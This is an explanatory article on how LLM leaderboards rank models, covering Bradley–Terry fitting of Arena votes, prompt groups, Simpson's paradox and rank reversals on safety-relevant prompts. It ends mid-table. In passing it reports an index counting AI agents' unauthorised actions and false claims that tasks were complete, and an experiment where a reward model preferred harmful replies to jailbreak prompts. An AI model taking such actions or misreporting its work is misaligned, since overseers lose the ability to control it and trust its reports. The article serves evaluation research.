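# Conditional rankings and rank reversals when judging model alignment across kinds of prompt

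## Model rankings, prompt groups and reversals

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a written request, called a prompt. There are now hundreds of these models, and people choosing one often start from a leaderboard, which ranks models by a single score. The score is usually an average over many prompts, such as requests for computer code, requests for bedtime stories, and questions about taxes or a rash. Models have different strengths, so the model with the best average may do worse than others on the prompts that matter to a hospital or a software team.

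Most leaderboards rest either on votes about which of two answers is better or on pass/fail marks for a fixed set of test items.

### From votes to scores

The best-known votes come from Arena, a public website that opened in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The site suggests no prompts, so visitors can type anything. It picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation if the choice is still unclear, and then presses one of four buttons: the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than marks because strangers are unlikely to agree on one grading scheme, but each of them can pick the better of two answers.

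The procedure has changed little since. The site draws two new models after each vote, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), and a vote counts towards the rankings only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that 27.5% were ties, including votes for "both are bad".

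To get from votes to a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. Each competitor gets one number, its Bradley–Terry score. If model A has score a and model B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins, so a difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance. The formula uses only this difference, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. The analyst therefore has to fix the zero by convention, for instance by setting one model's score to 0.

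Fitting the model means finding the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. The site does not show all pairs of models equally often, so Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the chance that the site would draw that pair. Otherwise the frequent pairings would dominate the fit. Arena still reweights votes for this reason, and it waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

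The published scores look like chess ratings, for historical reasons. Arena began with the Elo system, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. Most language models on the site are fixed versions, and the site holds the full record of votes, so in December 2023 LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry, under which the order of the votes makes no difference. The look of the scale survived the change. Arena multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step that it calls purely cosmetic. On the Elo convention a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and with scores in points the formula becomes

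P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(a − b)/400)).

A lead of 50 points gives about 57%, because ten to the power −0.125 is about 0.75 and 1/1.75 is about 0.57. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and 400 points gives 91%. Since a tie counts as half a win, 57% would mean roughly 43 wins, 29 losses and 28 ties in 100 votes at the tie rate that Jung and colleagues found.

A gap of about 50 points can separate models that are far apart on the list. On 22 November 2026, the main text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and used 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a far cheaper model, had 1,476. The 51-point gap gives Gemini 4 Carbon an expected win rate of about 57% against GLM-5.3-Flash.

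Among 427 models there are 90,951 possible pairs, each of which could have its own win rate. Bradley–Terry replaces these win rates with 426 free numbers, which lets it rank two models that have never been compared directly. It also imposes a single consistent order: if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C, by at least as wide a margin as in either of those pairs. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the standard case that no set of such scores can reproduce. The formula also doesn't include the prompt, so the same pair of scores applies whether the prompt asks for a sonnet or asks about chest pain.

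### Pass rates on a fixed benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed list of test items. Testers run each model on the items and record 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. A model's pass rate is the average of its row, and the ranking sorts models by pass rate. Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such a table for REAL, a benchmark for agents that carry out tasks in a web browser, with 44 systems and 233 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest pass rate at 0.747, followed by an Anthropic computer-use agent at 0.727. Cells in the table can be empty, and if two systems attempted different items, part of the gap between their averages may be due only to one having easier tasks.

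A model's pass rate on a fixed set of items can be interpreted without reference to other models, whereas a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only relative to other models' scores. Fixed items are also cheap to run and easy to repeat. Chiang and colleagues grant this, but object that such items can leak into the data on which developers train their models, and that many realistic requests have no agreed right answer to mark against. For a reader interested in one kind of prompt, it matters more that a benchmark's makers choose which items to include and how many of each kind, while the mix of prompts on a public arena depends on what visitors choose to type.

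### Groups, mixes and reversals

A *prompt group* is a subpopulation of prompts that share a feature, such as topic, language, length or risk. For example, all questions about medicine form a group. Groups can overlap, so a long question in Spanish about a drug dose belongs to several. Arena has kept separate rankings for eight occupational fields since November 2025, including software, law and government, and medicine and healthcare, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). None of the eight is a group of harmful requests.

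The *prompt mix* is the share of each group in the data behind a score. Software and IT prompts accounted for 3,086,586 of Arena's votes on 22 November 2026, a third of the total. The mix reflects who submits prompts. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of prompts in the 2025 votes were about programming and software development. They also found 205 near-identical requests to count the letter r in "strawberry", a trick question popular with people who test models.

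It can also shift while every model stays the same. In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into battles. Arena says those chats lean towards coding and towards longer and harder prompts. LMSYS faced this problem in 2023, when an older version of GPT-4 scored 1,201 and its replacement scored 1,152. Voters may have preferred the older version, but the site had retired it that summer, and LMSYS could not rule out that the prompts or the voters had changed since then. It therefore put the older version back online to collect new votes.

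An *aggregate ranking* orders models by scores averaged or fitted over all prompts together, like Arena's main text list. A *conditional ranking* is an order that holds for one group, like Arena's list for software and IT. The group can shrink to a single prompt. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, let every score depend on the prompt z, so that

P(A beats B on z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a(z) − b(z)))),

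and the ordinary model is then the special case in which a and b take the same values for every z.

A *rank reversal* occurs when two models rank in one order in the aggregate and in the opposite order in a prompt group. For example, on 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked the older of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus ahead on its software list but behind in the aggregate. All three models below ran at their "High" setting.

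| Model | Score, all prompts | Score, software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 (1st) | 1,549 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 (5th) | 1,534 (9th) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 (10th) | 1,540 (5th) |

The swap looks large by rank, fifth and tenth against ninth and fifth, but it is small in points. A six-point lead in either direction corresponds to a win rate of 51%, and chance alone could produce a reversal of that size. The rise from 1,501 to 1,540 doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 is better at software than at other things, because scores from separate fits have no common zero. All three models in the table gained more than 20 points from the first column to the second. The informative figure is the 12 points that Opus 4.7 gained on Opus 5.5.

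### What "alignment" means in a ranking

Loosely, an aligned model is one that behaves as people want. To rank models by alignment, evaluators need something they can count, and they have used at least three different things.

The first is preference, by which the model whose answers people choose more often is the better aligned one. The Arena score measures preference directly.

A test of refusal should measure two error rates: how often a model helps with harmful requests, such as one for help with a poisoning, and how often it declines harmless ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses everything would get full marks on a test with only harmful requests, so a fair test also needs harmless ones, including some that merely sound alarming. Behavioural benchmarks often test refusal alongside other conduct. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tests 24 models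 on 904 scenarios, covering 37 behaviours in six categories such as honesty, safety and corrigibility (roughly, whether a model accepts correction and oversight). An AI system does the scoring, which the researchers checked against human judges. The *Alignment Leaderboard* built on those scenarios ranks models by pass rate and includes a question on whether a model refuses harmful requests.

Evaluators also rate or count harm directly from what a model does. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, described a Risk Index in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests include dual-use questions in virology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts crafted to get round a model's safeguards), and overconfidence on exam questions. Because this index is also an aggregate, a model could improve its rank by becoming less sure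 of its exam answers, even if it also became more willing to help with a virus. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that counts failures in real sessions with AI agents, including unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete, rather than using votes about answers.

These measures can give conflicting results for the same answer. If someone asks for help tracking a former partner's phone, a model that complies may win that person's vote but fail the refusal test and receive a bad harm rating. Whether votes reflect safety at all is in dispute. Jung and colleagues, citing earlier studies, hold that votes constrain safety only weakly.

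Safety-relevant prompts are those where a bad answer can cause harm. They include both harmful requests and innocent questions with high stakes, such as a parent asking about a child's dose of paracetamol. Chiang and colleagues ran an automatic filter for unsafe content over Arena's first nine months of prompts, and it flagged 3%. That figure leaves out most innocent questions with high stakes, so it doesn't measure the size of the whole group, but it suggests that harmful requests can have very little weight in an aggregate score.

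### When to split a ranking

For someone who cares about one kind of prompt, the case for a separate ranking is strongest when those prompts are a small part of the mix and the models differ a good deal on them. But small groups also have few votes, which can make a separate ranking worse than the overall one. SQL, the language of database queries, accounts for 0.6% of Arena's prompts. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes, and that Arena would have to collect around a million votes in all to get them.

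Ranking models separately for each kind of prompt gives imprecise results when there are few votes of each kind. In the worked example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post that released the site's ranking code, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on the mid-2025 votes with 1,124 points and a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so on 0.6% of the same data it would be about 83 points either way. Only 63 points separated the first model from the tenth. A reader who wanted the best model for SQL would learn almost nothing from a ranking with margins that wide, and might do better with the aggregate ranking, provided that models which do well on other prompts mostly do well on SQL too.

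## How averaging over prompts hides or creates a reversal

A rank reversal can happen in three ways. In a true crossover, each model is better on some kinds of prompt, so their overall order can depend on the prompt mix. Testers can also give the two models different mixes. Finally, a single Bradley–Terry fit can rank two models differently depending on which other models are included. Models A, B and C below and all their figures are invented.

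### A crossover that the mix outweighs

Suppose that A beats B on 55% of everyday prompts but on only 30% of safety-relevant ones. If safety-relevant prompts make up 3% of the mix, about the share that an automatic filter flagged in Arena's early data, A's overall win rate is

0.97 × 55% + 0.03 × 30% = 54.25%.

On Arena's scale, A leads B by 35 points on everyday prompts and trails by 147 on safety-relevant ones. A still ranks first in the aggregate, by 30 points, so B's large advantage on safety reduces A's lead by about five points.

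To find the share at which the order flips, let A's win rate be p on everyday prompts and q on safety-relevant ones, and let s be the safety-relevant share. A's overall win rate is (1 − s)p + sq. Setting this to one half and solving for s gives the break-even share:

s* = (p − ½) / (p − q).

In this example, B leads overall only when more than 20% of the prompts are safety-relevant, because its lead on those prompts is four times as large as A's lead on everyday prompts. The threshold is A's lead divided by the sum of the two leads, each measured from 50%, which gives 0.05/0.25.

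If safety-relevant prompts make up 3% of the total, B could win all of them and still lose overall, because A's 55% win rate on everyday prompts would give it 0.97 × 55%, or 53.35%, of all comparisons. At that share, safety-relevant prompts can reverse the overall head-to-head result only if the leader's win rate on everyday prompts is below 0.5/0.97, or about 51.5%, which corresponds to a lead of about 11 points on Arena's scale.

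Jung and colleagues saw the same effect in Arena's votes, where some models did especially well on kinds of task that were a small part of the data, which had little effect on their aggregate ranking. Crossovers can also involve large groups of prompts. If each model leads by the same margin on its own group, the break-even share is 50%, so a model can be better on nearly half of all prompts and still rank second.

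*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users prefer them in that order and 40% in exactly the reverse order. The Bradley–Terry ranking follows the majority and puts f last, although f is the favourite of 40% of users. In another population, ten equal groups hold ten different orders, and each user's favourite is among the top three models. Every pair of models has the same win rate in both populations, so the ranking is also the same. The example is about kinds of user, but the paper allows a user's type to include the task, so it also applies to kinds of prompt. Win rates pooled over all prompts therefore can't show whether rankings differ greatly between kinds of prompt, but votes sorted by group can. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) ranked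 models separately for each language family and found that Arena's top five models were, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their overall ranks.

### Simpson's paradox from unequal mixes

A reversal can also appear without a crossover. Suppose A and B each attempt 1,000 benchmark items, but A gets mostly easy ones and B mostly hard ones.

| Model | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | All items passed |
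|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 of 900 (90%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| B | 95 of 100 (95%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

B does better than A on both easy and hard items, yet scores 30.5 percentage points lower overall because A's total mostly reflects easy items and B's mostly reflects hard ones.

In Simpson's paradox, a relationship that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data. Pearson described it in 1899 and Yule in 1903, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021), but it is named after Simpson, who wrote about it in a 1951 paper. His example was a medical treatment that men and women had received in unequal proportions. The encyclopedia distinguishes the paradox from cases where an effect differs between groups. The aggregate order is wrong for every group in Simpson's paradox, but for only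 some groups in a crossover.

Giving both models the same mix removes the paradox. If a share h of the items is hard, A passes 90 − 50h per cent and B passes 95 − 45h per cent, so B leads by 5 + 5h percentage points for every possible h. The lead is 5.5 points on A's original mix and 9.5 on B's. With a shared mix, the overall lead is a weighted average of B's leads in each group, so it must be positive when those leads are all positive.

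Testing both models on the same mix of prompts doesn't stop an average from hiding a crossover, because an average of positive and negative differences can have either sign. In the example with everyday and safety-relevant prompts, A and B answered the same prompts, as they do in any direct vote, and the average still hid B's advantage.

On a fixed benchmark, systems face unequal mixes of prompts when some of them skip items, while on Arena the mixes become unequal over time because models come and go as the prompts change. Arena chooses which models to pair without regard to who is asking, so at any one moment all active models should face much the same prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates the effect of these changes with four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 battles. Most early battles use the first kind of task, and later ones move towards the second. One of the models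 beats another 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second, so it would win 55% on an even mix. When the researchers retired the losing model halfway through, most of the battles so far had been on the task it was weaker at. It and one other model ended up ranked too low, and the remaining two too high. Because the researchers chose the win rates, the simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking but not how often it does. There were many opportunities for this to happen, though, as by spring 2025 the researchers counted 205 models that Arena had all but stopped showing to voters without listing them as retired.

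Simpson's paradox is probably uncommon in data with no particular structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put its probability at no more than about 3% in randomly generated tables. This should only partly reassure a leaderboard's readers, because analysts can group prompts in very many ways and the prompt mix doesn't shift at random.

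How analysts define the groups also matters. Average verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell within every band of school grades. The encyclopedia attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each band up to the next and so lowered the average of the band they left. Splitting by grade would wrongly suggest that students had got worse. Analysts can safely split prompts by topic or language, because the user chooses both before any model answers. Splitting by the number of turns in a conversation is riskier. If a model resolves easy questions in one turn, only its hard conversations go on to a second, and a separate ranking for long conversations would penalise it for resolving the easy ones quickly.

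### What one Bradley–Terry fit estimates

So far the overall comparison has been a plain average of win rates or pass rates. A leaderboard with many models instead fits one set of scores to all the votes, and averaging scores isn't the same as averaging win rates. Suppose A beats B on 60% of everyday prompts, which are 90% of the mix, and on 1% of the rest. A leads with an average win rate of 54.1%. In Arena points, A leads by 70 on everyday prompts and trails by 798 on the others, so the weighted average puts A 16 points behind. Arena points use a log-odds scale, which stretches near 0% and 100%, so averaging scores gives more influence to groups where one model nearly always wins.

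A Bradley–Terry fit is based on wins, so with only two models it follows the average win rate. Frick and colleagues point out that win rates averaged over prompts no longer obey the Bradley–Terry formula, even if the formula holds exactly for each prompt. To rank models for a given prompt mix, they therefore average the win rates over that mix and fit new scores to the averages.

A third model shows why the formula fails. Divide the prompts into two equal groups, and let A beat B 90% of the time in both. Model C is as good as B in one group and as good as A in the other. Over all prompts, A beats C 70% of the time (the average of 90% and 50%), and C beats B 70% of the time for the same reason. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of A beating B must equal the odds of A beating C times the odds of C beating B. That gives 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a win rate of 84%. The true rate is 90%,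 so no set of scores can match all three pairs. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that a single Bradley–Terry model can't represent a mixture of several.

The fitted scores are then a compromise that depends on how often each pair played. If A and B had each played only C, the scores would imply that A beats B 84% of the time. If all three pairs had played equally often, they would imply 87%. Yet A's win rate against B is the same in every group. Statisticians have long known that odds behave this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mixing groups uniformly keeps most common measures of association within the range of their values in the separate groups, but not the log-odds ratio.

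### Hidden context and the Borda count

In the example with C, pooling shrinks A's lead without changing the order, but in other cases it can change the order too. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the fitted model. The paper is about training chatbots, where developers use people's choices between answers to learn a score for each answer. Leaderboards use the same fitting formula, and their hidden context includes the prompt itself.

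They prove that, with unlimited votes and every pair equally frequent, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count. The Borda count comes from voting theory, and here it means an option's average win rate against all the options on the list. The reason lies in how the fit works. The best-fitting scores make each model's predicted total of wins equal to its actual total:

Σⱼ P(i beats j, according to the scores) = Σⱼ (actual win rate of i against j).

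When all models face the same opponents equally often, a higher score means a higher predicted total, so the model with the higher actual total must have the higher score.

The Borda order can differ from the order of average utility, where utility measures how good an answer is for the person who asked. The table below adapts an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues to three models and three groups of prompts. In this example, voters always choose the answer with the higher utility.

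| | Share of prompts | Specialist | Generalist | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in group 1 | 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility in group 2 | 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility in group 3 | 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Borda count | | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The specialist beats each of the other two models on 60% of prompts, and the generalist beats the baseline on 90%. The specialist has by far the highest average utility and wins both of its match-ups, but the generalist has the higher Borda count because it beats the baseline more often than the specialist does. (The Borda counts include half a win for each model against itself.) A Bradley–Terry fit to these win rates puts the generalist 25 points ahead of the specialist. The fitted scores predict that the generalist beats the specialist on 54% of prompts, but the actual figure is 40%.

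The fit has created a rank reversal for the 60% of prompts in group 1. Removing the baseline from the leaderboard would put the specialist first again, even though neither the specialist nor the generalist would have changed.

How often models are compared can affect a ranking as much as which models are included. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two answers are almost tied in direct comparisons, but the first beats a third answer 57% of the time and the second beats it 52% of the time. When the third answer's share of the sampled answers rises from 2% to 4%, the first answer replaces the second at the top. More data would not prevent this, since the example already assumes unlimited data. Arena's reweighting of votes guards against this problem, but it can't undo the effect of the baseline in the table, where all pairs already count equally.

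Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the order of average utility if every option's utility varies around its own average with the same distribution, independently of the other options. Specialised models don't meet this condition, because their utility varies much more from prompt to prompt than a generalist's.

Votes alone don't contain enough information to rank models by average utility. Suppose that B's answers always have a utility of 0, while A's have a utility of 3 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. A's average is 1, so A is better. If A's utilities were 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1, and B would be better. In both cases A wins half the votes, so any method that uses only the votes must give the same ranking in both and get at least one of them wrong.

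This matters for safety because a vote records which answer was better but not by how much, so a slightly friendlier tone can count as much as a correct drug dose. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so training on their votes teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. The minority loses much more from this than the majority gains. Siththaranjan and colleagues also see a case for the Borda count, since giving full weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views decide the outcome.

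They also tested the effect of pooling on a safety dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one scoring model on each half and a third on both. They then gave each model pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful, and separately checked how often it picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

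| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful reply higher about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so it could not have replaced the pooled model for general use. These were 2023 models that scored answers, and the hidden context was the raters' instructions rather than the prompt, so the percentages don't carry over to leaderboards. But in this experiment, pooling did weaken a safety judgement that half of the data clearly supported.

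### When no reversal can occur

If two models cross over, meaning each is better aligned on at least one group of prompts, then whichever model an aggregate ranking puts first, the order is wrong for at least one group. A reversal can still happen without a crossover, because of Simpson's paradox, in which a model that is better in every group ranks lower in the aggregate.

If one model has a higher pass rate in every group and both models face the same mix of groups, averaging cannot reverse their ranking. The mixes can even differ if the better model's lowest group pass rate is above the other model's highest. For example, if B passed 95% of easy items and 92% of hard ones, while A passed 90% and 40%, no choice of mixes could put A ahead. If the two models' ranges of pass rates overlap, as they do in the table of easy and hard items, some choice of group sizes will produce a reversal.

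Suppose that the Bradley–Terry formula holds within each group and that A has a higher score than B in every group. Then in every group A beats each third model more often than B does. If all pairs of models face the same prompt mix, this remains true after averaging, so A has the higher average win rate. If all pairs also count equally in the Bradley–Terry fit to the votes, A must rank above B, by the Borda result, whatever other models are on the list. But A's lead over B can still be smaller than in any group, as it was when model C joined the comparison.

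## How much rankings move between groups of prompts

Much of the evidence on how far rankings move comes from one dataset, a public release of Arena votes from April to July 2025. Research teams have split it by language, topic and tag, and reached different conclusions about which split matters. The differences they found depend partly on how they sorted the prompts and on the small number of votes in some groups.

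### How analysts form prompt groups

The makers of a fixed benchmark can sort its items by hand. In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, each question belongs to exactly one of 57 subjects. Arena receives too many prompts for that, so its 2025 release uses ten category tags, including code, maths, creative writing and specificity. One prompt can have several tags. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives the example of a request for five catchy brand names that combine Lego and résumé building. The request has the tags for domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy, but neither of the two tags for creative work.

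Overlapping tags make separate rankings harder to interpret, because one vote can count in several of them. If two models swap places on both code and maths, both swaps may rest largely on the same votes. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) leaves out category rankings for this reason. The study with the Lego example instead uses a regression in which a model's score on a prompt is a baseline plus an adjustment for each of the prompt's tags. This separates the tags, but the resulting "maths" ranking is a prediction for prompts tagged only maths, which may be rare. The same regression can use prompt length as a number rather than in groups. For five models from 2023, the data supported a partial order on short prompts, but beyond about 1,130 tokens (word fragments) each model could have held any position.

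Sorting prompts by language gives groups that don't overlap. Moondra and colleagues sorted prompts into 116 languages and then into language families, such as Slavic, Afro-Asiatic and Germanic, which includes English. But this also sorts the voters, and people who write in Polish may prefer a different style of answer from people who write in English, whatever the question. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), which ranks 28 models, reports significant differences in preference between demographic groups of voters. Arena's release doesn't identify voters, so a difference between languages could come from the models' command of each language or from the voters' tastes.

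Jung and colleagues derived their groups from the prompts themselves. A language model wrote a short English description of each prompt's topic, a second model turned the description into an embedding (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together), and a clustering algorithm grouped the embeddings into 400 clusters. A third model then arranged the clusters into 53 categories under eight broad headings, and the researchers moved 13% of the clusters by hand. More clusters would have given more specific topics but fewer votes in each. To test whether such choices affected the result, they repeated the procedure with between 100 and 600 clusters and checked whether each prompt fell in a category whose ranking was close to or far from the overall one. The repeats agreed on this for 86% of prompts.

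Sorting prompts into the wrong groups usually makes real differences between the groups look smaller. Suppose again that model A beats model B on 55% of everyday prompts and 30% of safety-relevant ones. If half the prompts in the safety group are really everyday ones, A's measured win rate there is 42.5%, so B's lead looks much smaller than it is. If more than 80% are everyday prompts, the reversal disappears from the measured results.

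Benchmark errors can also create differences in rankings. *FormInv* (Thomas and Thomas, 2026) audited MathCheck, a benchmark that includes reworded maths problems, and found that four rewordings across 129 groups had changed the problem's meaning, making the recorded answer wrong. Removing these items moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among four models, because it had given the recorded answers to them while other models had not.

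Some groups of prompts are correctly sorted but contain almost no information, so a ranking based on them would mean very little even with plenty of votes. For example, Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that were only a greeting, and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those battles.

### Rankings by language

Moondra and colleagues make the strongest claim that rankings differ between groups of prompts. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking of 52 models to 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties, then fitted 388 more rankings to groups defined by language, language family, task tag and combinations of these. They conclude that the overall ranking is largely misleading and that language accounts for much of the disagreement.

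Part of their case is that most votes cancel out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same two models offsets them. Their abstract puts the share at nearly two-thirds of decisive votes, and their main text at 72.28%. Adding ties to the total would give 59%, so that doesn't explain the discrepancy. But neither figure shows that groups disagree. If the favourite in a pair wins a share w of the votes, the cancelled share is

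2(1 − w),

so 72% means that favourites win about 64% of the time on average. If they won exactly 64% in every language and on every task, 72% of votes would still cancel.

They also argue that the leading models are nearly tied. In May 2026 the top 50 models on Arena's site were within 50 points of each other, which they convert to a win probability of at most 53%. On Arena's scale, a 50-point gap means 57%. They got the lower figure by using the number e in the conversion where Arena uses 10, although they also write that 400 points means odds of about ten to one, which is true only with 10. With enough votes, even a small gap can be well established. In their own fit to the 2025 data, scores run from 1,144 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 867 for Magistral, and that 277-point gap gives Gemini an 83% chance of beating Magistral.

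The paper describes the spread of scores within language groups as two orders of magnitude larger than in the overall ranking. It interprets this as a sign that voters within a language agree, but very small groups also produce huge spreads. If a model wins every vote it receives in a group, no finite score fits best, and the software stops at some arbitrary large number. Taken literally, a spread a hundred times the overall 277 points would mean odds of about 10⁶⁹ to one, which no set of human votes could support.

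Moondra and colleagues kept any group with at least 50 votes. Linking 52 models by direct comparisons takes at least 51 votes, so a group with only 50 can't place them all on one scale. In their example from Italian creative writing, voters compared Llama 4 Maverick with GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 with an Amazon Nova model, but never compared a model from one pair with a model from the other. The fit still puts all four in a single order.

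They also scored each group's ranking on the votes used to fit it. A ranking of 52 models has 51 free parameters, so it can fit most of the votes in a very small group, including those that went that way by chance. The same problem affects their remedy, which is to use a small set of rankings instead of one. Five rankings cover over 96% of votes, where a vote counts as covered if any of the five predicts it with enough confidence. Five random rankings, each making predictions with near certainty, would cover 31 votes in 32, or about 97%.

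Random groups offer a fairer test, and Moondra and colleagues fitted rankings to some. Rankings by language had much larger spreads than those for random groups. This would be strong evidence that language matters if the random groups held as few votes as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. Rankings by task tag had spreads closer to those of the random groups. Tasks may matter less than languages, but group size could also explain the result, because the ten tags make much larger groups than most of the 116 languages do.

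Grok-4 ranked third overall but last, at 52nd, in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali. This fall may also reflect a small number of votes. The Grok-4 version in the data dates from 9 July 2025 and the votes end that month, so it had at most about three weeks to collect votes, and probably only a few were in these languages. With so few votes, even a very good model can come last by losing them all.

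There is better evidence that some of the language differences are real. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the Arena votes into four groups by language. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, they estimated a 42% to 47% probability that two groups prefer different models. The disagreement was usually between English and languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian. Random variation has probably inflated these figures, because they come from the most extreme pairs.

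Their test on held-out votes is more convincing. They chose some mixtures of models to do well on the pooled votes and others to do as well as possible in the weakest language group, then measured win rates on the 20% of votes they had kept back. The mixtures chosen for the weakest group won more often in the weakest groups and only modestly less often in the strongest. That would be unlikely if all languages shared one ranking. But the test compares mixtures, so it doesn't show how far any single model moves in the rankings.

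### Rankings by topic

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each of their 53 categories and compared each ranking with the overall ranking. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Category | Correlation with overall order |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
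| Web front ends | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

A model's overall rank was a useful guide even in data processing, where the order differed most, but some models moved a long way. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three of them were in the top five for data processing. Noise alone can lower a rank correlation, but it is unlikely to lift three models from one developer at once. Jung and colleagues asked a language model to explain the votes, and it attributed the Claude wins to correct and precise handling of structured data. That is plausible, but it is only an AI's guess at the voters' reasons.

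MiniMax-M1 is the clearest single case. It ranked 19th overall but first in maths, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses, a win rate of 82% with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. This differs from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors, which is too much to be explained by the researchers having checked thousands of combinations of model and category. A test that didn't use the votes also supports the result. When Jung and colleagues had two AI judges mark answers to maths problems with a definite solution, MiniMax-M1 ranked fourth for accuracy.

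The evidence is much weaker for a result closer to alignment. On prompts about political or historical disputes, Kimi K2 fell 16 places from its overall rank, the largest drop of any model. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 such prompts, which gives an average of about 44 answers for each of the 53 models. They warn that Kimi K2's sample is small, and it probably had fewer answers than average because its version dates from 11 July 2025.

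### Bias that appears only after a split

Fixed benchmarks can have enough items in each group to avoid this problem. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to show less gender bias and measured whether other biases changed. They used BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social groups. One question describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is the good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no reason to prefer either, so the right answer is that the question can't be answered. The clear version includes the teachers' experience and reviews, which determine the answer. Half the questions are ambiguous and half are clear.

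Over all questions, accuracy improved for every model and every social category. The split told a different story for questions about physical appearance:

| Model | All questions, before and after | Ambiguous | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68.7% → 75.1% | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 65.7% | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% |
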